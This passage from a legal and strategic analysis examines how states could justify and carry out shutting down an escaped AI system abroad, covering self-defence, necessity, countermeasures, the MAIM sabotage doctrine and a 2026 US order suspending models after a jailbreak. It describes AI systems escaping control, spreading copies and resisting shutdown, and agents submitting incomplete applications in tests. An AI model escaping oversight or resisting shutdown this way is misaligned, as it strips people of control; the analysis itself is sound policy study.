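A similar rule for data centres would suit cases where a government is slow because it can't decide. In the worked example, if waiting for B took up the whole 24-hour decision step, a two-hour limit would cut the total by 22 hours, from 92 to 70. That is still longer than the 48-hour window, so A would also have to find the system faster.

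Advance consent to force is much harder to rely on. Under a 1960 treaty, Britain, Greece and Turkey could each take action to restore the constitutional order of Cyprus. Turkey cited this when it invaded in 1974, but Cyprus denied that "action" included invasion. Some lawyers also doubt that a state can waive its protection from force by treaty, or that such a waiver still holds once the government objects. Others answer that a state that freely accepts a narrow intervention in advance gives up no more than one that invites foreign troops in. An AI treaty could avoid most of this dispute by listing the acts it allows, such as a remote shutdown, and leaving out bombing.

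### An armed attack that nobody ordered

Without consent, A's strongest claim would be self-defence, because it is the only ground here that clearly permits force. Article 51 of the Charter preserves this right "if an armed attack occurs". A must report its measures to the Security Council immediately but doesn't need the Council's approval first, so a veto cannot stop it from starting.

The damage has to be serious enough to count as an armed attack. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice (ICJ) separated the gravest uses of force, which count as armed attacks, from lesser ones. *Cyber Warfare* reports the Tallinn rule that a cyber operation can reach this level, and adds that such attacks are hard to identify. A grid failure that kills hospital patients could plausibly qualify, but the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal would fall far short because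 it damaged nothing.

The law is less clear on whether an attack can lack a human author. Article 51 does not specify who must carry out the attack. The Security Council affirmed the right of self-defence after 11 September 2001, when the attackers were a terrorist group, and many states have since claimed it against such groups. The ICJ has been more cautious. In 2004 it described self-defence as a response to an attack by one state on another, and in 2005 it left open what a state may do about large-scale attacks by irregular forces.

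An uncontrolled AI system is even further from the ordinary case because no person or group directs it. Lawyers who read the right of self-defence narrowly can argue that an attack requires intent. In the *Oil Platforms* case (2003), the ICJ considered whether mines and a missile had been aimed specifically at the United States. States have also treated accidents differently from attacks. When India fired a missile into Pakistan by mistake in March 2022, Pakistan protested and asked for a joint investigation but did not claim a right to strike back.

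Lawyers who read Article 51 of the UN Charter permissively reply that it protects the victim, whose need for defense is the same whoever is responsible. It would be strange if a state could shoot down a drone launched by rebels but not one launched by a computer program. The comparison with the missile India accidentally fired into Pakistan in 2022 also works only for a single malfunction. A system that keeps attacking, and changes its methods when the state blocks it, behaves more like an enemy than a stray missile. The permissive argument seems stronger for a sustained campaign, but no court has ruled on such a case.

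In *Architecture Without an Architect*, Chesterman (2026) calls for transparency rules that keep every AI system attributable to a person, a company or a state. With such rules, a threatened state would know whom to contact, but it still would not have an attacker in the legal sense, because the company that built an escaped system did not order its actions.

Even if A has a right of self-defence, its use of force must be necessary and proportionate. It cannot lawfully bomb a building if its own engineers can stop the servers remotely. Once fighting starts, A must also follow the law of armed conflict, which protects civilian objects. This could restrict an attack on a commercial data centre that runs a hospital's records alongside the dangerous system. The general plea of necessity would not excuse a breach of these rules because, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross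 (ICRC), the law of armed conflict was made for emergencies and allows the plea only where it explicitly provides for it.

### When an attack is imminent

A needs a theory of anticipatory self-defence if it acts during the warning window, or if the damage so far is small and it expects something far worse, but not if an armed attack is already under way.

The traditional test comes from an incident in December 1837. Canadian rebels were receiving supplies from the American side of the Niagara River on a steamer called the *Caroline*. British forces crossed the river at night, set the ship on fire and sent it towards the falls. At least one American died. In 1841 the US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The British government accepted the standard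 and claimed to have met it.

Some lawyers who read the UN Charter restrictively think it replaced even this narrow right to act before an attack, because Article 51 uses the word "occurs" and not "threatens". Others accept the right when an attack is visibly about to start. On either view, a rapid gain in AI capability does not by itself justify self-defence, because it doesn't show that an attack is about to start.

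Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, published a broader set of principles in 2012 for attacks by non-state groups. He would judge imminence by several factors together:

- how immediate the threat is
- how probable an attack is
- whether it would belong to a continuing pattern of attacks
- how much harm it would do
- whether the defender is likely to get another chance to act effectively with less collateral harm

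A state could also find an attack imminent without knowing exactly where it would happen or what form it would take. The British and Australian governments endorsed this approach in 2017.

The last factor matters most for AI. No single strike can stop a system that has already spread, so under the *Caroline* test A might have to wait until its best opportunity had passed. But the same reasoning is dangerous between rivals, because during a fast takeoff every week may look like the last chance to stop the other side's training run. Bethlehem's defenders can point out that probability is also on the list, so a state needs good evidence that an attack will come as well as a closing opportunity to prevent it.

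### A host state that is too slow

A also has to justify using force inside B when B did not attack it. In September 2014, the United States told the UN that it could strike Islamic State in Syria because the Syrian government was "unwilling or unable" to prevent attacks from its territory. In 2016, the legal scholars Elena Chachko and Ashley Deeks counted about ten states that had explicitly endorsed this doctrine. Mexico and Brazil are among the states that have objected to it.

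The objectors have a serious point about fairness. B may have done nothing wrong, yet foreign missiles would land in its cities because another government has judged it incompetent. Powerful states make such judgements about weaker ones far more often than the reverse. Supporters answer that sovereignty includes a duty to control what happens on one's territory, and that A's citizens should not have to die because B can't fulfil that duty.

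B's conduct in the hypothetical falls between the usual categories. B is willing to help and may be able to shut the system down in three days, but A has only two. The doctrine would help A only if "unable" means unable in the time available. That reading is reasonable, because help that came too late would not protect A, but governments developed the doctrine for terrorist groups that had operated in a country for months or years. A should at least ask B first, say how long it thinks it has, and offer technical help. A's case becomes much easier if B's own operator admits that it has lost control and cannot regain it in time.

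### Osirak and Iran

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor near Baghdad. Israel said that Iraq intended to make bombs there and that the reactor would soon contain fuel, after which a strike would spread radiation over the city. A government might make the same last-chance argument about an AI system that has not yet spread.

Twelve days later the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter. The British representative said there had been no instant or overwhelming need for self-defence, effectively applying the *Caroline* test without naming it. The US ambassador gave the narrower reason that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. So the states that condemned the strike did not all reject anticipatory self-defence, although none thought Israel had shown enough to justify it.

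Governments were more divided in June 2025, when Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and military sites and the United States bombed three nuclear facilities nine days later. Israel said it faced an existential and imminent threat. The United States reported its strikes to the Security Council as collective self-defence, or defence of an ally. G7 leaders affirmed Israel's right to defend itself but did not say the strikes were lawful. Many Arab and Muslim-majority states condemned the strikes. The head of the IAEA said its inspectors had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a nuclear weapon.

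The international lawyer Marko Milanovic argued that Israel's use of force was almost certainly illegal, because Iran had no nuclear weapon and was not known to have decided to use one. Defenders of the strikes replied that Israel and Iran had been exchanging missiles since April 2024, so Israel was fighting a continuing conflict and did not have to prove that a new attack was imminent. This argument would not help A much unless it was already fighting B.

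The United States and Israel began a larger campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026, while American and Iranian officials were still negotiating, and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Secretary-General Guterres condemned both their use of force and Iran's retaliation. In March the Security Council condemned Iran's attacks on its Gulf neighbours, but it never condemned the strikes that started the war, and the United States could have vetoed any resolution that did.

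Lawyers who favour a broad right to use force can see a trend between 1981 and 2026, with governments growing more tolerant of preventive force. Lawyers who favour a narrow right answer that few governments endorsed the legal argument for preventive force, even if they sympathised with Israel, and that silence about an ally's war is not a legal opinion. The narrow reading seems more accurate. If one state bombed a data centre in another solely because an AI system there had become more capable, most states would probably call the attack illegal, but the UN Security Council would not condemn it if the attacker or a close ally held a veto.

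### B's duty to prevent harm

B has duties too, and A's options short of force depend heavily on whether B has breached them. Under the leading case, *Corfu Channel* (1949), a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. In October 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The ICJ never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania watched the channel so closely that it must have known about them and had not warned anyone.

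The rest of the case is a warning to A about acting alone. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the channel for mines without Albania's permission, partly to secure evidence. The court ruled that this had violated Albania's sovereignty, even though Albania had failed in its own duty. Albania had to pay about £844,000, while its only remedy was the court's declaration that Britain had broken the law. Such a mild consequence might encourage a government facing a catastrophe to act without permission.

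Lawyers call B's duty due diligence. It requires reasonable effort, not success, and it mostly depends on what B knew. Neither OpenAI nor the US government knew about the Medicare break-in when it happened, so Australia would have had trouble showing that the US had breached this duty. Mandatory incident reporting would give governments this knowledge and therefore a duty to act, so a government that wanted to avoid responsibility might prefer not to receive reports. Some lawyers address this problem by asking what B should have known. Other lawyers and some governments doubt that due diligence is a binding rule for cyber operations.

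Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue for a much earlier duty, under which states must already regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They base this duty on the right to life combined with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse inaction against serious or irreversible harm. They acknowledge that the principle's legal content is still debated, and its status as a general principle of international law is a large part of what they are trying to establish.

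If they are right, B could be in breach before any dangerous act. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, some duties require precautions, so a state can violate them even if no harm follows. B would then owe it to A to end the breach and fully repair any injury. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration between the United States and Canada, the tribunal went further and specified what a Canadian smelter had to do to stop its fumes from damaging American land. The final award came in 1941, well over a decade after the complaints began.

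### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act that a state may take in response to another state's prior wrong. *Cyber Warfare* cites the Tallinn rule that countermeasures can include cyber operations if they are proportionate and directed at the responsible state. The machines in the hypothetical belong to a private company. Unless B directed or controlled the company's conduct, that conduct does not count as B's, and B's wrong would have to be its own failure of due diligence.

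Twelve hours of argument may not be such a failure. If B is making a reasonable effort, A has no right to countermeasures, however great the damage. A also acts at its own risk, because an honest mistake about B's conduct does not make A's response lawful. This is probably the worst gap for A, which can rarely tell from outside whether officials in B are stalling or struggling with a hard technical problem.

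Countermeasures also may not involve force or violate basic human rights, so A could not shut down B's hospitals to pressure its government. They should be reversible as far as possible. Pausing servers with their contents saved meets this condition much better than wiping them.

Before acting, A must call on B to meet its obligations. Normally A must also announce its decision and offer to negotiate, but under the Commission's articles it may skip those two steps for urgent measures needed to preserve its rights. The demand can be a single message, so this procedure would take very little time.

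Lawyers disagree about whether shutting down the system counts as a countermeasure. A countermeasure is supposed to make B comply, and freezing B's assets would put pressure on it to do so, whereas stopping the servers does what B should have done itself. A strict lawyer would say that A therefore needs another ground for the shutdown, while a more permissive one would answer that ending the breach serves the purpose better than merely punishing it. The permissive view makes more sense in an emergency, but *Corfu Channel*, where Britain also did something that Albania had neglected to do, favours the strict one.

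### Necessity, condition by condition

The plea of necessity does not require wrongdoing by B, so A could use it even if B is doing its best. Under Article 25 of the Commission's articles, which is worded in the negative, a state may not invoke necessity unless it meets all of the article's conditions.

State A must be protecting an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. Hospital patients and a national power grid easily qualify as essential interests, and in the hypothetical the harm has already begun. The argument is harder to make in the warning window. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), a dispute over dams on the Danube, the ICJ said that a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain and inevitable, but it found Hungary's environmental fears too uncertain. Forecasts of what a more capable AI system would do are likely to be even less certain.

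The act must also be the only way to protect that interest. A fails this test if it could disconnect from B's networks, or if B could finish the shutdown in time, even if either option would cost more. If copies of the AI are spread across several countries, A might also have to explain how stopping the ones in B would protect that interest.

A must not seriously impair an essential interest of B or of the international community. A precise shutdown of the affected machines could satisfy this condition. Cutting power to a whole region of data centres probably couldn't, because A would be protecting its own hospitals by disrupting hospitals elsewhere.

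State A can plead necessity only if the obligation it wants to break allows that plea. Necessity cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, a rule that states may never set aside, such as the ban on aggression. Some scholars think it could excuse a small use of force that falls short of aggression, but most doubt it. A should therefore treat necessity as a ground for cyber operations but not for air strikes.

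Finally, A loses the plea if it contributed to the danger. Diamond, writing about pandemics, calls this condition "noncontribution" and argues that the value of the defence depends on how sound its elements are. According to the Commission, a contribution must be substantial, not just incidental, to defeat the plea. Tribunals have still reached opposite results on the same facts. After Argentina's 2001 financial collapse, one arbitral tribunal held in 2005 that the government had contributed too much to rely on necessity, and another found in 2006 that nobody had proved this.

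For AI, this condition might bar the plea for the states most likely to need it. If A's intelligence service built the system, or A released it as a weapon and lost control, A clearly contributed. If a private company in A developed the model and criminals copied it to B, the answer depends on whether A was careless in supervising the company. Selling B the chips seems too remote to count as a contribution. The duty to regulate that Druzin and colleagues propose would strengthen A's complaint against B but weaken A's own plea, because A could have breached the same duty if it had let its companies race ahead.

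Lawyers who take a restrictive view want these conditions to be strict, because states have long used "necessity" as a pretext. Permissive lawyers see necessity as the natural legal justification for responding to a disaster with no wrongdoer, and Germany and the Netherlands accept that it can apply to cyber emergencies. Both sides would leave the final judgement to someone other than state A, probably years later. Even if the plea succeeds, A may still have to compensate state B for its losses.

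### The *Torrey Canyon* and the treaty that followed

On 18 March 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground between the Isles of Scilly and Land's End, carrying 119,328 tons of crude oil, according to i-law's *International Maritime Conventions Volume III*. The Liberian-registered ship lay outside British territorial waters. It broke up after salvage crews failed to refloat it, and on 28 March British aircraft began bombing the wreck to burn the remaining oil. Britain offered no formal legal justification, and no government protested. The International Law Commission later used the case as an example of necessity.

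Britain had waited ten days, until the ship was beyond saving and every gentler method had failed. Coastal states wanted a clearer right to act sooner, and they adopted a treaty in Brussels on 29 November 1969. The *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas* (PacLII, 1969) allows a coastal state, after a maritime casualty, to take the measures on the high seas needed to prevent grave and imminent danger from oil. Normally it must first consult the state where the ship is registered and notify the owners. In "cases of extreme urgency" it may act without doing either, but must report without delay afterwards.

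The coastal state makes this decision itself, and the treaty checks abuse afterward. A state that goes further than reasonably necessary must pay compensation, and the other side can take the dispute to conciliation and then arbitration. The legal argument therefore takes up none of the time available to act.

To judge proportionality, the treaty considers how likely and how large the damage would be without action, how likely the measures are to work, and how much damage they may do. A rough way to combine these is:

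probability of damage × size of damage × chance that the measure works > damage done by the measure

Suppose, with invented figures, that A faces a 40% chance of losing $50 billion and a shutdown has a 50% chance of preventing the loss. The expected saving is $10 billion. The shutdown would pass if it cost B and its customers $2 billion, but not if it cost them $15 billion. The treaty does not require this calculation, and a money total leaves out deaths, but an AI agreement could use the same three factors.

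An AI version of the 1969 treaty would require B to give up much more. The treaty applies on the high seas, where no state is sovereign, whereas data centres stand on B's own land. A wrecked tanker is worth little to its flag state, while a frontier AI cluster costs billions and may be a country's most important strategic asset. The treaty also excludes warships and other government ships on non-commercial service. An AI agreement that copied this exception would leave out military and intelligence systems, which could be among the most dangerous.

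The treaty also came slowly. Governments signed it 32 months after the accident, and it took effect in May 1975. A 1973 protocol extended it to other hazardous substances but came into force only in 1983, according to IMO's *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas*. Governments have since amended the list of substances, and an AI agreement would need a similar way to update its technical triggers without renegotiating the whole text.

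The table lists the legal grounds A could invoke if B is slow to act. It does not cover whether any of these acts would stop the system or start a war.

| Legal ground | Conditions | Permitted acts | Required notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consent during the crisis | Permission from somebody entitled to speak for B | Whatever B allows | The request to B |
| Consent given by treaty | A treaty in force whose conditions A meets | The acts that the treaty names | As the treaty provides; two hours' silence can be enough in the US-Liberia model |
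| Self-defence, restrictive reading | A grave armed attack by a state, already under way or visibly about to start | Necessary and proportionate force | Immediate report to the Security Council |
| Self-defence, permissive reading | A grave attack by anyone or anything, under way or imminent on Bethlehem's factors, and B unwilling or unable to stop it | Necessary and proportionate force against the system in B | Immediate report to the Security Council, and a request to B first if time allows |
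| Countermeasures | A prior wrong by B, such as a failure of due diligence | Proportionate measures without force, reversible where possible | A demand that B comply; A can skip advance notice and the offer of talks if the measure is urgent |
| Necessity | Grave and imminent peril, no other way, no serious harm to B's essential interests, no substantial contribution by A | Measures without force, on most views | None under Article 25 |
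| 1969 Convention (ships only) | Grave and imminent danger of pollution after a casualty on the high seas | Proportionate measures against the ship or cargo | Consultation first, or a report without delay afterwards in extreme urgency |

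## Strategic studies: whether one state acting alone could be fast enough, and at what risk

A state acting alone can halt a developer or data centre at home, or interfere with machines in another country. At home, it already has authority over the company and the hardware. Abroad, even a government willing to argue about legality afterwards must find the right machines, stop them in time and avoid starting a war.

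### The order of 12 June 2026

In June 2026 the United States cut off access to two AI models worldwide about a day after officials heard of a problem. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations for cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), they found it almost by accident while stress-testing the model, and the discovery triggered the government's response.

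The dates and times below (US Eastern) come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which relies partly on unnamed sources.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| Thursday 11 June, night | Amazon calls administration officials |
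| Friday 12 June, early | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model, without success |
| 1 p.m. | By phone, the government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a written export-control order |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable |
| 26 June | The government lets selected US organisations use Mythos again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
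| 1 July | Public access to Fable returns |

The government took less than a day to decide, and Anthropic carried out the order in less than five hours. The worked example allowed 36 hours for those two steps. However, nobody had to spend time on attribution, because everyone knew whose model it was. Anthropic also complied only after receiving a written order, having resisted hours of requests and let a 90-minute deadline pass, so a government without a legal instrument ready would have had to keep negotiating.

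The Commerce Department used an "is informed" notice, a letter telling one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter cites a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the regulation that allows such notices. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

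The Commerce Department saved time by skipping consultation. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026). Members of the House had already asked whether the department complied with a statutory process of interagency review and public notice (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog raises a more basic doubt about whether a company "exports" anything when a foreigner sends its model a prompt and gets a reply.

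An export order is also poorly suited to a loss of control. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Americans lost access only because the company couldn't check nationality in real time. The order didn't require Anthropic to stop running the models on its own servers, as a government would need it to do if a system had escaped its developer's control. The case is therefore good evidence of how quickly Washington can withdraw a product, but much weaker evidence of how quickly it could contain an escaped system.

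### What the mistake cost

The order was probably a mistake, at least on the evidence that prompted it. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same software vulnerabilities. Fable had also shown how to exploit one of them, but every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model the order did not cover.

Anthropic was judging its own product, but others shared some of its doubts. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen the Amazon report, told Axios that the response seemed far out of line with the report's contents. A source familiar with the government's thinking answered that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by pausing access itself.

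The government took about a day to impose the measure and 18 days to undo it, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Meanwhile, the shutdown weakened the cyber defences of allied countries that had come to rely on the models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). An order to power down several large data centres on equally weak evidence would have done far more damage than this false alarm did.

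### American powers since June

The United States still has no comprehensive federal law on AI (Slaughter and May, *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight*, 2026), so an emergency order has to rest on laws written for other purposes. One candidate is section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which lets the president close wire communication facilities after proclaiming a state or threat of war. No court has decided whether a data centre counts as such a facility.

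Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. It would give the Department of Homeland Security a dedicated power to order developers to do so, after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. The department could fine a company $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

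The bill's most useful part is the duty to keep a working switch, which would shorten the execution step. The reporting rule is much weaker. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, more than seven times the 48-hour action window in the worked example. The bill also covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so both limits might have excluded it.

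President Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will consult AI companies, infrastructure providers and the public. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and the government's role. LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026) says its tasks include reviewing how companies report incidents and recommending a stronger federal response under existing authorities. Trump did not say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*.

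Clayton has since said the force is considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). His example was Anthropic agents that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August. Officials told the company to help the affected organisations and prevent a repeat. So for now, the force can make demands by telephone, as the White House did on 12 June before sending a letter.

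### China's emergency framework

China has a more complete structure on paper. Its Emergency Response Law sets out four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for early signs, response, and rebuilding. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, the national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025 a national standards committee applied the four phases to generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. Providers of public-facing models must also pass a security assessment before release, so regulators know which companies to contact.

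The committee's guidelines are not binding and cover the companies' own response. They mostly concern harmful content and ordinary security failures, not a system that resists being switched off. But Chinese authorities have broader powers under the Cybersecurity Law, which allows them to restrict network communications in a region during a major security emergency, with the State Council's approval. After deadly riots in Xinjiang in July 2009, the government cut most of the region's internet access for about ten months.

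The best recent test of how fast one state can act alone was China's response to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026. Central regulators moved fast to restrict it at state-owned enterprises and government agencies, citing data security. China's computer emergency team warned that the agent could misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important production data.

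No published timeline gives the hours between warning and restriction, so the OpenClaw case can't be compared directly with the American order. The restriction also covered what state bodies could install, which is easier to control than a developer's own machines. China might well be faster than the United States at ordering a company to stop, because the company has little chance of resisting. Getting bad news to China's leaders would probably take longer than issuing the order, given how Chinese officials have handled earlier crises.

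### Beyond the border

A domestic shutdown, like a joint one by two governments, works best before the system has spread beyond a few known clusters. OpenAI needed ten days to find the last running version of one family of models even on its own machines, and a domestic order would not bind the foreign owner of a rented server.

A state would find it harder to stop a rival's system than one built by its own companies. The US government could order every American laboratory to stop, but that would not stop a Chinese project, and the Chinese government faces the same limit. In a fast takeoff, a government may therefore hesitate to halt its own companies, because it would lose its lead without removing the danger. Proposals to sabotage rival projects are meant to solve this problem.

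### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025. The paper argues that a state that built superintelligence first might be able to disarm its rivals, but would endanger everyone if it lost control of the system. To prevent either outcome, rivals would sabotage any project that seemed close to success, and each state would hold back because it expected this.

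"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a standoff in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage rival projects. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes relations between the great powers. The threats escalate from spying and covert interference with training to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centres. To keep the standoff stable, the paper proposes that governments make these steps clear to each other, build data centres far from cities and allow rivals some view of their projects.

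A simple calculation shows how reliable the threat has to be. A government goes ahead with its project if:

(1 − *p*) × value of success > cost of trying + *p* × extra loss if stopped

Here *p* is the chance that a rival stops the project in time. If, using invented values, the government gains 100 by succeeding, loses 5 by trying and loses another 10 if it is stopped, it holds back only when *p* is above about 86%. If being stopped meant a loss of 1,000, as it might under nuclear retaliation, a chance of about 9% would be enough to deter it. Sabotage is a much milder punishment, so it deters only if it is very likely to work. A threat of wider war would raise the loss but would be harder to believe.

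### Seeing the project and agreeing on the line

MAIM requires each state to know roughly how far its rivals have got. Large data centres are easy to spot from space, and *Superintelligence Strategy* also expects spies to get inside AI companies. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold disputes this in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He argues that counting chips can miss a better algorithm, and that a breakthrough may come too quickly for intelligence agencies to notice. More aggressive spying could also raise tensions.

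*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, 2025) replies to critics that deterrence can tolerate imperfect information. That is true if the punishment is severe, but when it is mild, every project that spies miss lowers *p* and makes a secret attempt more attractive. The 2026 incidents also suggest that good spying may not be enough, since OpenAI's own staff saw the agents' traffic for weeks without understanding it.

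Defining the red line is a separate problem because no single event marks a "bid for dominance" as unmistakably as a nuclear explosion. The clearest candidate is what *Superintelligence Strategy* calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research by themselves. But automation increases gradually, and economists looking at the same public data can disagree about whether today's systems have passed the threshold for self-sustaining growth. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that the line has to come early enough to leave time for a response. An earlier line would allow more time to respond, but it would also prohibit more ordinary research and so be harder for governments to accept.

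MAIM's defenders can fairly reply that nuclear powers also lived with vague red lines and learned to clarify some of them by talking, but those powers had years of crises in which to learn.

### Stopping the project without starting a war

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), doubt that sabotage would be reliable enough to deter anyone. Stuxnet, the best-known case of digital sabotage, supports their view. The program, generally attributed to the United States and Israel, took years to prepare and destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and was soon enriching uranium at its previous rate. An AI developer can recover even more easily because it can store copies of a model in several places, so the model could survive the destruction of a building and the chips inside it.

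Repeated sabotage could still slow a project, and a government might give up if it expected constant interruptions. This argument is reasonable for a race that lasts years, but weaker for a project that needs only a few more weeks.

*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, RAND, 2025) raises the question of retaliation. Under mutual assured destruction, a state strikes only if attacked, whereas under MAIM it would attack first, in peacetime, because of what a rival might soon build. The target may see this as the start of a war. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposed MAIM, relies on the lower steps to limit that danger, since covert sabotage of a training run is easier to ignore than a missile strike.

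The June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites are not an encouraging precedent. They did not resolve the dispute, and a much larger war followed eight months later. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but China and the United States both have them.

Mueller has since proposed a different approach. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls for the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, without trying to restrict the pace of AI progress. This strategy depends less on perfect intelligence about a rival's laboratory, but it would do little to stop a system that nobody controls.

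### MAIM in a fast takeoff

A faster takeoff rules out the milder responses first. A state with a year can spy, complain, interfere covertly and watch what happens. If it recognises only the last doubling in capability, which took between four days and two months in the earlier worked example, it may have to choose between attacking physically and doing nothing. It also has less time to check its evidence, and its rival has less time to back down.

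The threat may also be aimed at the wrong party. Deterrence works on governments that can choose whether to comply. Once an AI system has escaped, its home government would presumably stop it if it could, so threatening that government achieves little. A rival's sabotage tools might then be most useful if the home government invited the rival to help disable machines that both want stopped.

MAIM can still influence how governments behave, but mainly before the takeoff. Fear of sabotage may persuade them to accept inspections or avoid a secret crash programme. It may equally persuade them to hide and harden their data centres, which would make a later emergency harder to handle. Hendrycks and his colleagues are probably right that states would consider sabotage, but this does not show that it would come in time or that the threat of it would keep anyone safe.

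### Last-resort measures against a rogue AI

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), examines three measures that a state could in principle take alone and at short notice: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools deployed against the rogue system. The scenario is the worst case, in which the AI has already spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat.

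None of the three offered a reliable solution, according to the summary in Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025). Their effects were very uncertain, and all three would cause severe collateral damage and be hard to carry out. The first two would also harm people who depend on electricity and communications, including the responders.

A single state could begin any of these measures alone, but to complete it safely, the state would need many others to cooperate or at least hold back. Thousands of organisations in nearly every country run parts of the internet, and no government can order all of them to disconnect. An electromagnetic pulse of this kind comes from a nuclear explosion, so other nuclear powers would need a convincing warning that it was not the start of an attack on them. AI tools would have to enter foreign networks, whose owners might treat them as another intruder.

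### The wrong target and the wrong impression

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers. Some of the traffic passed through the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected Iraq. After more than three weeks, investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had advised them. A quick counterattack would have hit the wrong country. In the RAND exercise run by Smith and colleagues, a rogue AI carried out an attack, and players who suspected China wanted to treat it as an act of war.

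How sure a government should be depends on what it plans to do. As a rough rule, acting makes sense if:

probability of being right > harm if wrong ÷ (harm if wrong + benefit if right)

Suppose stopping the right system has a benefit of 100. If a needless pause at home does 10 units of harm, the government should act once it is more than about 9% sure it has the right system. If attacking the wrong nuclear-armed state does 900 units of harm, it should wait until it is more than 90% sure. These numbers are invented and leave out the harm of waiting, but they illustrate why acting fast is much more defensible at home. The June order, for example, was hasty, but its damage lasted less than three weeks.

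Even if a government identifies the right system, other states can misread its actions. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), Ben Buchanan explains that states often enter foreign networks defensively, to learn what an adversary is planning, but that the same access would let them attack. A state hunting for copies of an escaped AI would look much like one preparing for cyberwar, especially if it was also disconnecting its own networks and putting its forces on alert. The other side would have to interpret these actions within the same few hours.

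A message through the planned US-China incident channel could explain the intrusion before the other side discovered it. Sending the message would take minutes and is probably the easiest protection available. But the sender would have to reveal which machines it meant to enter, and a government that suspected its rival of running the system on purpose would have good reason not to send it.

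## Design studies: delegated authority and triggers for AI emergencies

Governments could settle some of these questions before a crisis by agreeing what counts as an emergency and who may act on it. Several research groups published designs for this in 2025 and 2026. Most describe in detail what should trigger an alarm but are vague about who could then order a response.

### What raises the alarm

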